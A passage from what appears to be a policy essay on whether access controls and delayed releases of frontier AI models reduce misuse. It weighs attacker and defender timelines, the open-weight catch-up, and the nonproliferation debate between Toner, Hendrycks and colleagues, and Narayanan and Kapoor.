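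Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, which means attackers take a little over a year on average. With a five-month delay, defenders have a 92 percent chance of finishing in time if they need one month on average, but only a 16 percent chance if they need two years. Even if the public release never came, the slower defenders' chance would rise only to 34 percent, because attackers would usually get the capability another way first.

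Leicht and Phillips-Robins think software owners may have needed only a few weeks' head start to deal with Mythos, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take much longer to prepare. A five-month delay before open models catch up is therefore much less useful against biological weapons, the threat people often cite to justify restrictions. Access controls could still help there if open models take longer to catch up in biology.

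### Predictions that could fail

If AI follows the chemical cases, identity checks should reduce misuse by individuals more than misuse by resellers, companies and states. A developer could test this by introducing the checks in randomly chosen countries first. Resellers, companies and states should then account for a larger share of misuse in those countries. If their misuse falls as much as misuse by individuals, the chemical cases are a poor guide. The developer would have to search for misuse equally hard in countries with and without the checks, because a change in detection could produce the same result.

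Protection should also last about as long as it takes for an equally capable open model to appear. One rough check is already available. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the Chinese company Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran both on the same cybersecurity test. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. The gap is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.3, so the difference is not statistically significant.

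The four-month interval fits the prediction, but equal scores on one test don't mean equal ability in a real attack. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, also has a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of open models. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in four and its predecessor in none. This suggests a substitute can go from useless to useful in a single release, which leaves defenders less warning than the average lag implies.

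If protection against this kind of attack did end in August, attacks should have become more common afterward. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October called "Black October". The timing fits, but a disclosure usually means someone reported a flaw, so a rise may partly reflect defenders' success. Lambert thinks more people and money are going into repairs. A better test would be whether attacks that investigators trace to open models rose after August while attacks traced to closed ones didn't.

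Programs that give defenders early access to a model should still benefit them after an equally capable open model appears, because the repairs they made remain in place. After that point, organizations in such a program should suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organizations that applied but had to wait.

A restriction that all the leading developers adopt on the same day should also reduce misuse more than one that a single developer adopts. If the two have the same effect, then users don't switch developers as easily as this comparison assumes, and a developer acting alone can achieve more than the drug cases suggest.

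### The dispute over limiting the spread of AI

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other malicious groups, a policy they call nonproliferation. The reasoning, as Toner describes it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. Because society can't reliably stop such attacks today, the argument goes, it has to keep the models that enable them away from those people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to do this by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

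The size of the possible harm is a strong argument for AI access controls. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and access controls reduce that chance by a tenth for five months. The controls would save about 417 lives in expectation, which could justify considerable inconvenience. But the 1 percent is a guess, and at 0.01 percent they would save about four.

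Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations like this because they see no sound basis for the probabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls nonproliferation infeasible and brittle. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and malicious people can ignore licensing rules, so restrictions would have to become ever more intrusive to keep working. Restrictions would also leave fewer developers in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could expose many products at once, as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. If someone leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defenses.

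This argument is much stronger against permanent restriction than against a short delay. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They put the gap between leading and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, and say that restricting access might help in the short run. They also consider chip export controls a modest measure.

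Toner calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the gap, but not trying to prevent the spread forever. She admits that if AI advances very quickly, the gap may be too short to avoid a catastrophe.

The two sides' slogans overstate how much they disagree about the next few months. They disagree more about whether temporary restrictions would stay temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments would go on to license new models and restrict open ones. The June 2026 order gives this warning some support, because it came less than two weeks after the White House had set up a voluntary review process. But the government lifted the order before the end of the month. The United States also overreached with its export controls on encryption software and rolled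 them back after court rulings and executive action, though that took much longer.

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For biological weapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These are also input controls, so in biology part of the dispute is about which input to restrict. Restricting physical inputs has an advantage because an attacker can't download them. But these restrictions share the weaknesses of other chemical controls, and a DNA seller in a country without screening could undermine them for everyone.

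*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies, but it accepts that they may be right about policy. Someone can therefore expect AI to be far more disruptive than Narayanan and Kapoor do and still doubt that restriction is the answer.

In Commey's model, the effect of restricting an AI model depends on who would find a substitute. With the model's illustrative rates, 61 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of ordinary defenders would find one within a year. Releasing the AI model's weights immediately would therefore help a larger share of ordinary defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would help casual attackers most, since almost none of them would have found a substitute.

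Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32 percent when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8 percent when he narrowed it. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

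Companies in the public debate also have commercial interests. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't join them.

### Where the comparison misleads

The chemical cases make AI controls look more durable than they are, because the cost of reproducing a given AI capability falls quickly, while the amount of ephedrine needed for a batch of methamphetamine does not. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Her argument applies to a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, but not to the most advanced models at any given time,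 which still need enormous numbers of chips to train. Export controls on chips therefore have a better chance of slowing a rival developer than of stopping a terrorist.

Other comparisons have their own biases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says model weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, since people can copy both weights and encryption software instantly as files. The comparison is right about how they spread, but encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws can be used for attack as easily as for defense.

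Intrusion software, which is used to break into computers, may be a closer match on both counts. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, added it to their dual-use list in 2013. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this listing the closest precedent for multilateral controls on a category of software. A study of whether it kept intrusion software from abusive buyers would probably be more informative about AI than another study of pharmacies.

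Access controls should prevent more of some kinds of AI misuse than the drug cases suggest, because nobody takes over a planned attack when a lone attacker gives up. Displacement should be greatest for fraud and the copying of commercial models, which, like the drug trade, bring in money for as long as they continue.
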